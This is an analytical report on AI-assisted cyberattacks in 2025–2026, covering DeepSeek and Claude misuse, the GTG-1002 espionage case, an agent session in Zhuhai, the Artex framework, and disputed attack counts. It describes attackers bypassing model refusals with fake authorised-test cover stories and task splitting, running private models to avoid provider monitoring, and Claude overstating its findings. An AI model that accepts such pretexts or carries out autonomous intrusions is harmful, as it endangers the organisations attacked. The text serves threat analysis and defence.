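Google reported that it had not yet seen fully automated hacking, but press accounts disagree about what it ruled out. Morris writes that Google had seen no completely automated campaigns. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not seen hackers run an automated system that both finds previously unknown software flaws and exploits them against real targets. That narrower version does not rule out fully automated campaigns that attack only known flaws. SecurityBrief Asia describes the change as incremental, but Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses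 a Significant Threshold*.

### Kang Lee on who can see an attack

Kang Lee works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *Dark models*, an opinion article of 28 September, Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and considers this a serious danger. Lee says Chinese developers don't report crimes committed with their products, whereas the American companies look for misuse and publish some of what they find. As a result, Lee argues, hackers can escape the authorities' attention and attacks keep increasing.

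American companies have learned a good deal about Chinese hackers by monitoring how they use hosted models. The American national security site Lawfare cites an earlier Google report that more than 20 China-backed groups used Gemini for tasks such as reconnaissance, research into software flaws, and translation. Google could count them because Gemini is a hosted model. If the same groups moved to DeepSeek, Google could no longer see that work, and DeepSeek would probably not publish its own count.

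But Lee's argument combines two problems. DeepSeek could report abuse of its hosted service if it wanted to or if Beijing required it, but it cannot see how people use downloaded copies of its models, just as OpenAI cannot with gpt-oss. Better reporting by Chinese companies would therefore help only with abuse of hosted services. A developer in California could not have seen UNC6508's use of models inside victims' networks either.

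Lee also discusses a case from Taiwan that shows how hard it is to identify a model from outside. In August the Israeli security company Dream described an attack in which up to eight AI agents worked over four days in early July. They mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised test. Dream couldn't determine which model they had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion with AI agents but didn't name a source.

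This is good evidence that investigators can be left unsure, but it doesn't show that a Chinese developer's silence was the cause. The model could have been American, in which case a provider hosting it might have had the records and missed the activity or kept quiet about it.

AI from any company can also make hackers harder to trace, so more openness from DeepSeek wouldn't fix the problem. In August 2026 Lawfare discussed SilkParasite, an espionage group that the security company Bitdefender had studied. The group uses AI to support its work and regularly changes its servers and the traces its programs leave, which makes it harder for researchers to connect one operation with another.

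Investigators can also stop hackers without relying on AI companies. On 26 August the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two tools that a Chinese contractor group had built, one for scanning networks and one for disguising where traffic came from. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate. Even a group with a private model needs servers and domains, which can expose it. But this group had operated since 2018, so seizing domains is not a quick substitute for an AI provider closing an account.

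### What Anthropic caught in September 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic made public the best-documented case of a provider catching state-backed hackers. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and was highly confident that the group, which it calls GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

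The hackers built a framework around Claude Code and used it for nearly every stage, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. They posed as employees of security companies running defensive tests. They also divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless, so Claude never received the whole plan.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In its shorter statement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

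At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The shorter statement originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. Even the corrected rate is far faster than a person could manage, which is one reason Anthropic gives for concluding that the AI was working largely alone.

Claude's refusals did not stop the attack, although Anthropic trains the model extensively to avoid harm. Anthropic detected the hackers through their sustained activity, then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning victims and sharing information with authorities. It could have done none of this if the hackers had been running a model on their own machines. The case suggests that monitoring how people use a model matters more than how often the model refuses.

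Banning the accounts may not have ended the espionage. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to some of the victims' networks to other teams for longer operations. Banning an account does not remove an intruder already inside a network, so the warnings to victims were probably at least as important as the bans. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so it would not know if the hackers moved to DeepSeek afterward.

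Just Security, an American site on law and national security, argues that the operation was discovered and stopped only because the hackers used a proprietary model. That is too strong, because a victim might eventually have noticed the intrusion. The group relied mostly on common open-source hacking tools, and Lawfare reports that some security researchers argued defenders should find such tools relatively easy to detect. But a victim might have seen only the attack on its own network, whereas Anthropic could connect attacks on about 30 organisations through the accounts behind them.

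Lee's contrast between companies that report cases and companies that don't is fair, but an American company's report can still leave other potential victims with little to search for. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, criticises Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same hackers had attacked them.

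### Whether safeguards still cost hackers anything

Defenders of strict safeguards can accept all of this and still argue that a safeguard is worth having if it makes attacks slower or riskier, even when some succeed. GTG-1002 had to invent a cover story, break its work into pieces and risk Anthropic discovering the whole campaign. It lost its accounts, and Anthropic used what it learned to improve its detection. In the second quarter of 2026, a China-linked group tried to use Gemini to design an automated system for the early stages of a break-in. SiliconANGLE reports that Google disabled the assets involved before the group had got beyond trying to build it.

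UNC6508's behaviour is perhaps better evidence for this reply than either of those cases. Setting up a model inside a stolen cloud network takes more work than opening an account with an AI company, and it gives the victim another chance to notice the intrusion. Free computing may be reason enough to do it. But if Google is right that the arrangement also keeps the group's requests away from commercial monitoring, this suggests the group thought avoiding that monitoring was worth some extra work.

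The two explanations for DeepSeek's popularity overlap. Hackers may want open weights largely because American companies filter requests and monitor and close accounts. If nobody monitored hosted models, a private copy would be much less attractive, and a group might as well use the best model it could afford. DeepSeek's low cost is the only advantage that would be just as useful.

The reply is weaker when applied to trained refusals alone. Slime22 reportedly got past Claude's refusals with much the same cover story as GTG-1002. Bloomberg's article doesn't date that break-in or report whether Anthropic noticed it, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's improvements after GTG-1002 were in place.

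How much safeguards hinder hackers also depends on how good the alternatives are. In October 2026 the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Hackers who give up a leading American model to avoid its provider's monitoring still lose some ability, but they lose less as open models improve.

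## How much of an attack the models carry out themselves

Analysts of the same break-ins disagree about how much of the hacking the AI does itself. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, an account of the Zhuhai case by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, credits the AI with everything, including the choice of targets. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the American security company CrowdStrike thinks AI hacking tools are "just doing what humans would do, faster" and against more targets.

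The dispute is harder to settle because people use "autonomous" for very different amounts of work. A scanning program can check 1,000 machines overnight unattended, but it follows a fixed list and moves to the next item when a check fails. An agent can work out what went wrong and try something its operator never mentioned. The most useful evidence therefore shows who made the decisions, especially who picked the target and who chose what to do after a failure.

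An attacker's skill is a separate matter from how much of the attack a model carries out. Someone who hands a whole job to an agent may be an expert saving time or a beginner who couldn't have done it otherwise, and the agent's commands may look the same in both cases.

### Two AI tools on 13 servers

In June and July 2026, the threat-intelligence firm Hunt.io investigated 13 servers in Hong Kong where hackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro together against government and financial targets.

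"Together" could mean that two models shared the work, or that DeepSeek's model made the decisions inside Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Either way, hackers can evidently combine American and Chinese tools. Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's own models, but users can connect it to another company's model. If the hackers connected it to DeepSeek's model, their requests would have gone to whoever ran that model, so Anthropic's monitoring would not have covered them.

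Unit 42 found a record of the instructions a person gave an AI agent and the steps the agent then took. Investigators need such a record to learn what hackers delegated, because the tools on a server are good evidence only of what they could have delegated.

### One instruction and 25,209 machines

On 7 May 2026 the operator in Zhuhai sent an agent a task over the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the session that followed, in which DeepSeek's model chose each step and the Hermes Agent framework carried it out.

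The operator had already done some of the thinking by writing the agent's procedure for using FOFA and the script that the agent used to send searches to it. FOFA is a search engine that lists machines connected to the internet and the software they run.

The agent started with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published exploit code, found 84 installations through FOFA and scanned them. The scan flagged one as vulnerable, but the attack failed because that installation lacked a setting the exploit needed. The model noted that there were few installations and that the number it could exploit was "probably 0", and decided to look for a flaw in more widely used software.

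The agent chose which software to target, which an ordinary scanning program could not have done. It compared how widely ten families of software were installed, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for recent exploits. It sorted them by stars, which users give to projects they like, and weighed each flaw's severity against the number of machines it might affect. It settled on n8n, a program that automates office tasks. FOFA listed 647,017 installations of n8n worldwide, including 25,209 in China.

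The model's reasoning was only partly sound. The model took the exploit's 258 stars as a sign that hackers were using it widely, but researchers and curious programmers give stars too. The severity rating and the number of installations were better reasons, and they were enough to lead the agent to a plausible target.

The agent sampled about 100 addresses from the 25,209 Chinese installations and contacted roughly 40 to learn which version they ran. Most did not respond. Three were running vulnerable versions, and the agent tried to attack them. The exploit needed a page that anyone could open without logging in. One of the three machines had pages of the right type, but all of those pages required a login. The model identified this requirement when it reread the exploit code, after it had sorted the machines by version. It then scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations and found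 no suitable page. By the end of the recovered record, the agent had not broken into any machine.

### What the failed session can show

The three vulnerable machines were among about 40 that the agent contacted, so the rate should be calculated from those 40 rather than from all 25,209 Chinese installations. If the 40 were typical, 7.5 percent of the installations, or about 1,900 machines, were running a vulnerable version. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.6 to 20 percent, or 400 to 5,100 machines, and it assumes that the agent sampled at random.

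A break-in required an open page as well as a vulnerable version. But a method that fails on a small sample can still work on a large one. If one installation in 1,000 met both conditions, an agent that checked 90 machines, roughly the number in this session, would have about a 91 percent chance of finding none. If it checked all 25,209, it would find about 25.

Unit 42 similarly thinks the agent failed narrowly, because the targets' settings stopped it and weaker settings would have let it in. This is fair, but the agent never got inside a machine, so the session provides no evidence of how well it would have handled lateral movement or recognised files worth stealing. Those stages usually require more judgement than running a published exploit.

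Unit 42 also says the system did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, which seems like an overestimate. Few hackers would check software versions by hand, and this operator had scanning scripts to do it. A fairer comparison is with a person who has a search engine, a scanner and an afternoon to read about recent flaws. Compared with that person, the agent saved some reading and some decisions, which is useful, but it probably didn't save hundreds of hours.

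UT Austin RSOC writes that the operator sent one instruction and "walked away", which goes further than the evidence. Unit 42's researchers could not recover any input from the operator after the first task. The operator may have left the agent alone, or may have sent messages that the researchers didn't find. The operator did give the agent other commands at some point, because one of them led it to start the file server that exposed the workspace.

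### Who made the successful break-ins

The more than 460 targets include both the agent's and the operator's own, and every success that Unit 42 confirmed was the operator's. Besides the three thefts through the Citrix flaw, the operator ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a data analysis program. The operator also attacked nine web servers and three remote-access systems, without a confirmed break-in.

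Poireault reports that the agent's attempts failed and that the Citrix thefts were manual. The trade summary in CybersecAsia instead credited the model with the attacks on all 460 targets and the three breaches, which contradicts the investigation's most important result.

The real number of successes may be higher. Unit 42 found signs of a batch attack on a list of machines, but the operator had deleted the list.

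In the attacks described as "manual", the operator still used software and may have used AI. The operator searched FOFA, ran homemade scanners and then attacked directly, as many hackers did before there were agents. The operator also maintained a program called 1DayNews that gathered announcements of new flaws from 17 sources, used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and sent alerts over Telegram. DeepSeek may well have contributed to the successful attacks in this way, though Unit 42 doesn't establish whether any of the alerts led to one. It also leaves open whether the operator or the agent downloaded some of the exploit code.

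The agent and the operator also had different targets. The agent attacked systems inside China indiscriminately, while the operator spent several days on a government body in Malaysia, adjusting the attack and returning through a proxy to hide where it came from. This persistence suggests that the operator wanted something in particular. The attacks on Chinese systems make it less likely that the whole campaign was espionage for Beijing, though a freelance hacker can have more than one customer.

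The Zhuhai case supports Meyers's view better than it supports the University of Texas headline, at least as a description of what worked in the spring of 2026. An AI ran an attack on its own for a while and chose its targets sensibly, but it achieved nothing, while its owner broke into several systems by older methods.

### Eight agents in Taiwan

Agents were much more successful in the July attack on Taiwan's government that Dream investigated. The digital ministry has confirmed this case, so it has more official support than any of TeamT5's.

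Dream counted 21 mapped systems, 85 compromised accounts and 2,500 personnel records. Mapping a system means learning how it is laid out, not necessarily breaking into it, so the number of compromised accounts is a better measure of access. The number of records is a poor measure of effort, because a single account that can open a staff directory might yield thousands at once.

Eight agents worked for four days, but that does not show how often a person stepped in. Someone might have checked the results every hour or only at the end. People evidently supplied the cover story of an authorised test, and presumably chose the Taiwanese government as a target. The case is evidence of what agents could do by July, but it can't be used to judge DeepSeek because the model is unknown.

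Agents had other successes in 2026, including the six-hour theft of login details described in Google's September report. By the end of the summer, it was no longer reasonable to treat the failure in Zhuhai as typical.

### Artex

In July 2026 Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released Artex, a free program that uses AI agents to test an organisation's defences. Hackers soon adapted it for real attacks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, but The New York Times and others give July.

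Artex is an agent framework built for hacking, and its user only has to state a goal in ordinary language. According to Greig, the FBI warned on 13 November that Artex could automate an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft, and that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access gives an intruder an administrator's powers, which are usually enough to read or change most of what is on a system.

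Li wrote on 8 October that malicious users had abused the tool, but did not name them. Li denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took the code down. As with withdrawing an open-weight model, this had little effect, because copies, modified versions and a commercial edition kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a news story, cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, about 90 percent of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the count measures the tool's popularity rather than the number of attacks.

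Google's public position changed quickly over the same months. On 8 September it reported that it had not yet seen fully automated hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advises defenders on "machine-speed intrusions" by hackers using Artex and similar tools. On 16 November Google declared that a "significant threshold" had been crossed, in a report that opens with hackers' growing use of autonomous systems made up of several agents.

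Google's researchers had been fairly restrained ten weeks earlier, so their change of tone is good evidence that these autonomous systems had become common in real attacks. It doesn't show that people had stopped taking part, because a hacker still decides to deploy such a system and can watch what it does.

Greig reports that Amazon's researchers found several groups linked to China using Artex to steal the keys that give access to AI models. The hackers used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. An operation like this needs less human attention because it doesn't run out of money or accounts. CJ Moses, Amazon's head of information security, similarly concluded that such tools had moved from experiments to sustained operations with minimal human intervention.

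### Why "nothing new" does not mean "nothing changed"

American officials have described the new tools much as Meyers does. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, issued an alert about what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), CISA thinks the tools let hackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more ways in, but don't change hackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit.

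Anthropic gave the 2025 espionage campaign its highest risk score, even though the hackers used about as many techniques as attackers it rates as medium risk. Anthropic considered the campaign different because an AI agent coordinated the techniques. A list of techniques wouldn't show whether one person can now run an operation that used to need a team.

Meyers told ABC that would-be hackers used to have the intent but not the skills, and that now "you only need the intent", which casts doubt on the idea that these are skilled people working faster. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian joked in the same article that even a grandmother without a laptop could use Artex. The FBI warned that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

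A beginner can run an ordinary attack in which the AI does nearly all the work. The two readings at the start of this dispute leave out this case, which may matter more than either of them. Meyers is right that defenders know how to stop the individual techniques, but they still face more attackers than before, and each attacker can try more things.

Skilled people may nevertheless get more from the tools than beginners do. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, thinks that users of such tools give up stealth and depth for speed (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The FBI similarly found that Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, but works too fast for defenders to keep up easily. This suits a thief who wants to grab data and leave, but a spy who hopes to read a ministry's mail for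 two years would want to be quieter.

*Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a less reassuring view from Amazon's executives, that attackers can blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces. The two views are compatible if they describe different stages of an attack. An agent may be easy to notice while it looks for a way in but much harder to notice once it has a real employee's login, and an expert would know when to switch it off.

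### Which model Artex runs on

Artex has no model of its own. Its user can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi or almost any other model, so a statement that hackers used Artex does not identify which model they used.

Greig quotes the FBI's finding that Chinese models are the most common on copies of Artex that attackers control, and that DeepSeek's Flash models "dominate" usage. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of capabilities, their relatively low cost, and a lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the work as a penetration test.

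This supports TeamT5's account much better than anything official available in August. The FBI looked at what attackers were running, and it agrees with Charles Li that weak safeguards are part of DeepSeek's appeal. Its reference to penetration testing also fits CAISI's results for GLM-5.2.

But the finding doesn't separate the effect of weak safeguards from that of low cost. DeepSeek's Flash models are lighter and cheaper than its Pro models, but less capable. Hackers who cared only about refusals would have little reason to prefer Flash, so their preference suggests that price or speed matters a good deal to people who run agents all day. The FBI's alert also covers both criminals and state-affiliated groups, which may prefer different models.

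### The breaches of US agencies

On 24 November The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a system used by the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint, describes the system as a network for analysing public material such as social media posts, satellite images and commercial data. The hackers got some unclassified information. People familiar with the matter said that classified material was safe and that the hackers were believed to have used Artex.

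At that time investigators did not know who was responsible. Two people told the Times that early signs pointed to China, including the use of Artex. The use of Artex is weak evidence on its own, because anyone could download it and criminals as well as governments were using it. Its original interface is in Chinese, but other developers had published versions in other languages, according to ABC News.

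Officials were more confident by 4 December, when the Times published a second report. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that they were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the intelligence agencies' system. They were less sure about two other breaches, but some officials and outside experts thought China-linked hackers using Artex had probably also attacked the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about suspects.

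Part of the new evidence came from SpyCloud, a Texas security company. Constantin reports that it gave the Times research from a server the hackers appeared to have rented. A server can be much better evidence than the choice of a free tool because it may hold the hackers' own files and records of who connected to it.

AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, says only that hackers tied to China are "suspected". The Chinese embassy did not immediately reply to Reuters, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations. "Tied to China" is looser than "state-affiliated" and could cover an intelligence service, a contractor or a criminal who sells to both. Microsoft has said that state-aligned Chinese groups use Artex. One of them is Salt Typhoon, which is known for breaking into American telephone companies. This makes a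 state operation plausible, but it isn't evidence that one of those groups attacked the CIA.

The day after the second Times report, the FBI issued a public notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, because the president ordered federal agencies to use the term. The FBI named no culprit in the notice. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau didn't identify the agencies the hackers had targeted either, although one was apparently the FBI itself.

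The FBI's notice lists signs that investigators can use to recognise an agent: fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that have failed, and immediate use of newly discovered logins. The changes after a failure are especially good evidence, because a fixed program would repeat the request or give up. Artex can also leave its name in file names and in the label it sends to websites to identify itself. Hackers can change both, so the name's absence is only weak evidence that Artex wasn't used.

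The model the hackers used against the US agencies isn't publicly known. DeepSeek is a reasonable guess because it is popular among Artex users. But a group able to get into an intelligence agency's network might choose differently from the average user, and the thefts that Amazon described would give hackers access to American models as well.

It is also uncertain how much the models do on their own. Officials told the Times that AI most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but that speed would still be possible with a person approving each important step. In its notice, the FBI calls the wider trend "largely automated", and ThreatRoundup adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. The officials also hadn't made clear how significant the breaches were.

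### The cases compared by autonomy

The table lists the cases from the one in which people did the most to the one in which the agent had the most freedom. The breaches of US agencies come last because too little is known to rank them.

| Case | What people did | What the AI did | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai operator's manual attacks, 2026 | Chose targets, ran scanners, attacked directly | Possibly pointed out useful flaws | Data stolen from three organisations; commands run on 11 systems | Possibly DeepSeek |
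| Anthropic's espionage case, 2025 | Chose targets, approved important steps | 80 to 90 percent of the work | A handful of break-ins | Claude |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Supplied the cover story; further role unclear | Up to eight agents worked over four days | At least 85 accounts and 2,500 records | Unknown |
| Artex attacks in the FBI's November alert | Set the goal | Planned and ran most stages | Privileged access in under three hours in some cases | Mostly DeepSeek Flash |
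| Zhuhai agent's session, May 2026 | Gave one known instruction | Chose the software, the targets and the exploits | No break-in | DeepSeek |
| US agencies, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Probably sped up several intrusions | Breaches of uncertain significance | Unknown |

The combination of tools on the servers Hunt.io reported doesn't by itself show how much of an attack the models carried out. The groups TeamT5 reported are hard to judge for the same reason, except for Slime22, which broke in and then had Claude Code do the lateral movement.

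The case where the agent had the most freedom is also the only one in the table with no success, but this doesn't show that autonomy makes attacks fail. Unit 42 could follow each of the Zhuhai agent's decisions because the agent had exposed its own files. In most successful attacks, investigators have only what the intruder left on the victim's network. From this they can tell that the commands came faster than anyone could type, but usually not whether a person was reading the results and telling the agent what to do next.

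## Whether attacks doubled, and whether AI explains it

TeamT5's claim that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks is about volume, so it could be true even if people made all the decisions and used the models only for routine tasks. It is the one figure in Bloomberg's article that could measure how much AI has changed Chinese hacking, but TeamT5 doesn't appear to have published the count behind it. The text NDTV carried doesn't state what was counted, over what period, or from what starting number.

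The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. Bloomberg reported that attacks more than doubled "since" the groups began using AI, which describes the timing but doesn't say AI caused the increase. The OECD entry, whose summary is machine-written, says hackers doubled their volume "by" integrating DeepSeek, which does make AI the cause, and it adds "independent" hackers to the state-affiliated ones. Lee keeps Bloomberg's order of events but links the doubling to DeepSeek and other open-source models, whereas TeamT5's figure, as Bloomberg reported it, concerns AI in general.

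### What counts as one attack

An "attack" can mean an attempt, such as one probe of one machine; an intrusion, in which the hackers get in; or a campaign, a series of attempts and intrusions with a common purpose. The count depends heavily on which meaning is used, as two figures for Taiwan show. 台灣大紀元's *9駭客組織鎖定台灣 半導體、政府系統成攻擊目標* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times, reports that the security company CYFIRMA was tracking 18 active campaigns against Taiwan by nine groups, nearly half of them Chinese. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, counted an average of 2.63 million attacks a day in 2025.

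AI doesn't affect attempted and successful intrusions equally. A group that hands its scanning to an agent could make ten times as many attempts without breaking into anything new. A doubling would therefore be unremarkable if TeamT5 counted attempts, but much more serious if it counted successful intrusions.

An apparent doubling could also be chance if the counts are small. Suppose TeamT5 saw four attacks in one period and nine in another of the same length. If the attacks were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, nine or more of the 13 would still fall in the later period about 13 percent of the time. Chance could not plausibly explain a rise from 400 attacks to 900.

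"Since they began" is also a vague starting point, because the groups probably didn't all adopt AI in the same month. TeamT5 may have compared each group with its own past or picked one date for all of them. It may also have compared a quiet few months with a busy few months.

### What else could double the count

Even a careful before-and-after count would not separate AI's effect from that of other changes over the same period. In an invented example, a group of hacking teams has 100 operators who each carry out 10 attacks a year, for a total of 1,000. The group hires 30 more operators, and each operator's attacks rise 60 percent, to 16 a year. The total is now 2,080, about 2.1 times the original. An observer who saw only the totals might credit AI with the whole increase, although neither change alone would have doubled the total.

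The 60 percent may not come from AI either. A better scanner, a newly discovered flaw in popular software or a contractor who sells ready-made access would also let each operator do more. The startup whose screenshots CyCraft found had at least four hacking groups as customers, so one improvement to its software could have raised the count for all of them.

The researchers may also have become better at noticing attacks. If TeamT5 used to see 40 percent of them and now sees 50 percent, its count would rise by a quarter with no change in the hacking. In the invented example, if there were 30 percent more operators and detection improved by this much, each operator would need to do only 28 percent more to produce the same 2.1-fold rise.

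Researchers need a group's scripts or logs to find out that it uses AI, and a group that attacks more often leaves more of these behind. So the groups that TeamT5 knows to be using AI may be the ones that were increasing their attacks anyway.

TeamT5 may already have records that would do much to answer these objections. The most useful test would be to compare the Chinese groups that adopted AI with those that did not, over the same months. If attacks by the non-adopters rose by 80 percent while attacks by the adopters doubled, AI would explain little. It would also help to know whether the increase came mainly in the kinds of work where the scripts show hackers using a model.

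### Attacks had doubled before

Chinese hacking has doubled before without DeepSeek, by at least two counts. According to Daily Herald's *China’s cyber sector amplifies Beijing’s hacking of US targets*, CrowdStrike detected more than 330 hacks by suspected Chinese government actors in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. RIA's *Cyber menu 2025*, a review by Estonia's state cybersecurity authority, notes that Taiwan reported in January 2025 that Chinese attacks on it had doubled. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, that same month. Some hackers were already using ChatGPT in 2024, but few people at the time thought AI was the reason for the increase.

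CyberMaterial (2025) describes private Chinese companies that recruit skilled hackers to find unknown flaws in widely used software, exploit them on a mass scale, and sell the access to several government customers. American officials and security experts blamed this arrangement for the surge in victims. Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Indiscriminate Attacks from China and Russia* quotes an expert helping a large Taiwanese security company analyse Chinese groups, who also traced the rise in attacks to changes inside China. If this market kept growing into 2026, it would have raised TeamT5's count whether or not anyone used DeepSeek.

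### QScan and QTRouter

On 26 August, two days after Bloomberg's article, the US Justice Department seized the domains of platforms that show what such contractors could do without AI agents. Lee identifies the scanner as QScan and the tool for disguising traffic as QTRouter. The FBI calls the group that built them QTFY. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and army.

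QScan was a distributed scanner, in which many machines shared the scanning and reported to central domains. An operator could scan twice as many targets by adding machines, without hiring more staff or using software that can reason about the results. The group was active from May 2018 until June 2026, when it scanned an American election system and failed to get in. Its intrusions in September 2024 reached Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

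So a large volume of scanning is poor evidence that hackers are using AI. An AI agent can do things that QScan could not, such as choosing a different flaw when an attack fails, but a count of attacks doesn't show that difference.

### What other organisations counted

No other organisation has repeated TeamT5's count, but several have published figures that overlap with it. None of the figures for 2025 or the first half of 2026 shows attacks doubling within a year.

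The best-known figures are the Taiwanese government's. *China Hit Taiwan With 2.63 Million Cyberattacks Daily in 2025, Report Says* (Fang, 2026) gives the 2025 total for attacks on critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, as 2.63 million a day. That was a 6 percent increase, which implies about 2.48 million a day in 2024. The bureau also logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024, but those were against government networks, so comparing the two numbers, as people often do, gives a misleading increase of nearly 10 percent.

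The bureau recorded 2.63 million attacks a day, or about 30 a second, so most of them must have been automated probes. The number also changes with political events. Reuters' *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025* (2026) reports that some of the attacks coincided with Chinese military drills. A count that ended during a tense month would show a rise unrelated to AI.

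Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs counts the security incidents that public bodies report to it, which is closer to a measure of actual harm. Its monthly security bulletin, *資通安全網路月報* (2026), lists 67 reports for April 2026, 18 of them from drills. The total was 16 percent lower than in April 2025, although the bulletin opens with a warning about AI finding software flaws on a huge scale. One month is a small sample, and spies try not to cause incidents that anyone would report. Still, if successful Chinese intrusions into Taiwan's government had doubled by the spring, one might expect some sign of it in these reports.

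Security companies report larger increases. CrowdStrike reported a 38 percent rise in targeted intrusions by China-linked groups in 2025, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026). Cisco Talos, another American security team, reported a 75 percent rise in China-linked activity for the same year, according to TechNadu's coverage of its review. The two companies have different customers and count different things, so the gap between their figures is a reason to be cautious about any one firm's number.

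Intrusions would double in a little over two years at CrowdStrike's rate and in about 15 months at Talos's. The doubling TeamT5 reported would therefore be roughly in line with the existing trend if TeamT5 compared 2024 with 2026, but a sharp acceleration if it compared one half-year with the next.

The nearest half-year comparison is a count by the security company S2W, published eight days before Bloomberg's article. *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5% in 1st half* (Park, 2026) reports that incidents involving the three countries' state-backed groups rose 7.5 percent in the first half of 2026, from 147 in the previous six months, an increase of about 11. If Chinese groups had doubled their attacks while the others held steady, they would have been responsible for only about 11 of the original 147, which is implausibly few. The count therefore makes a worldwide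 doubling within those six months very unlikely, but it doesn't refute TeamT5, because S2W may miss many of the attacks on Taiwan that TeamT5 sees.

The European security company ESET (2026) covers April to September 2026 in its latest report on state-aligned hacking. In the summary, ESET notes an increase in activity by groups aligned with Middle Eastern countries but does not mention one for China-aligned groups, although it describes a cluster of attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The report presents selected operations rather than a full count, so the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that attacks by China-aligned groups did not increase.

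### The rise in the autumn

Figures from later in 2026 show a much larger increase. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold.

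More staff can't plausibly explain a change of that size in half a year. AI is a better explanation, and many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve it. A single widely exploited flaw or a break-in at a supplier that many companies share could also produce a burst of reports. The British and Japanese figures make it easier to believe that AI can multiply attacks, but they can't confirm that it had done so for Chinese state-affiliated groups by August, because they cover attackers of every kind and the months after Bloomberg's article.

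Another wave of articles about Chinese hackers and Chinese AI followed in late October, but it does not confirm that attacks doubled. *Chinese Hackers Are Using Chinese AI Tools Now* (Sexton, 2026), posted on the American political site HotAir on 30 October, lists CrowdStrike and DeepSeek among its keywords. This suggests that the story came from CrowdStrike, not TeamT5. The original report remains unidentified, and until someone identifies it, the post adds no evidence of how many attacks there were.

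### What the security companies' agreement is worth

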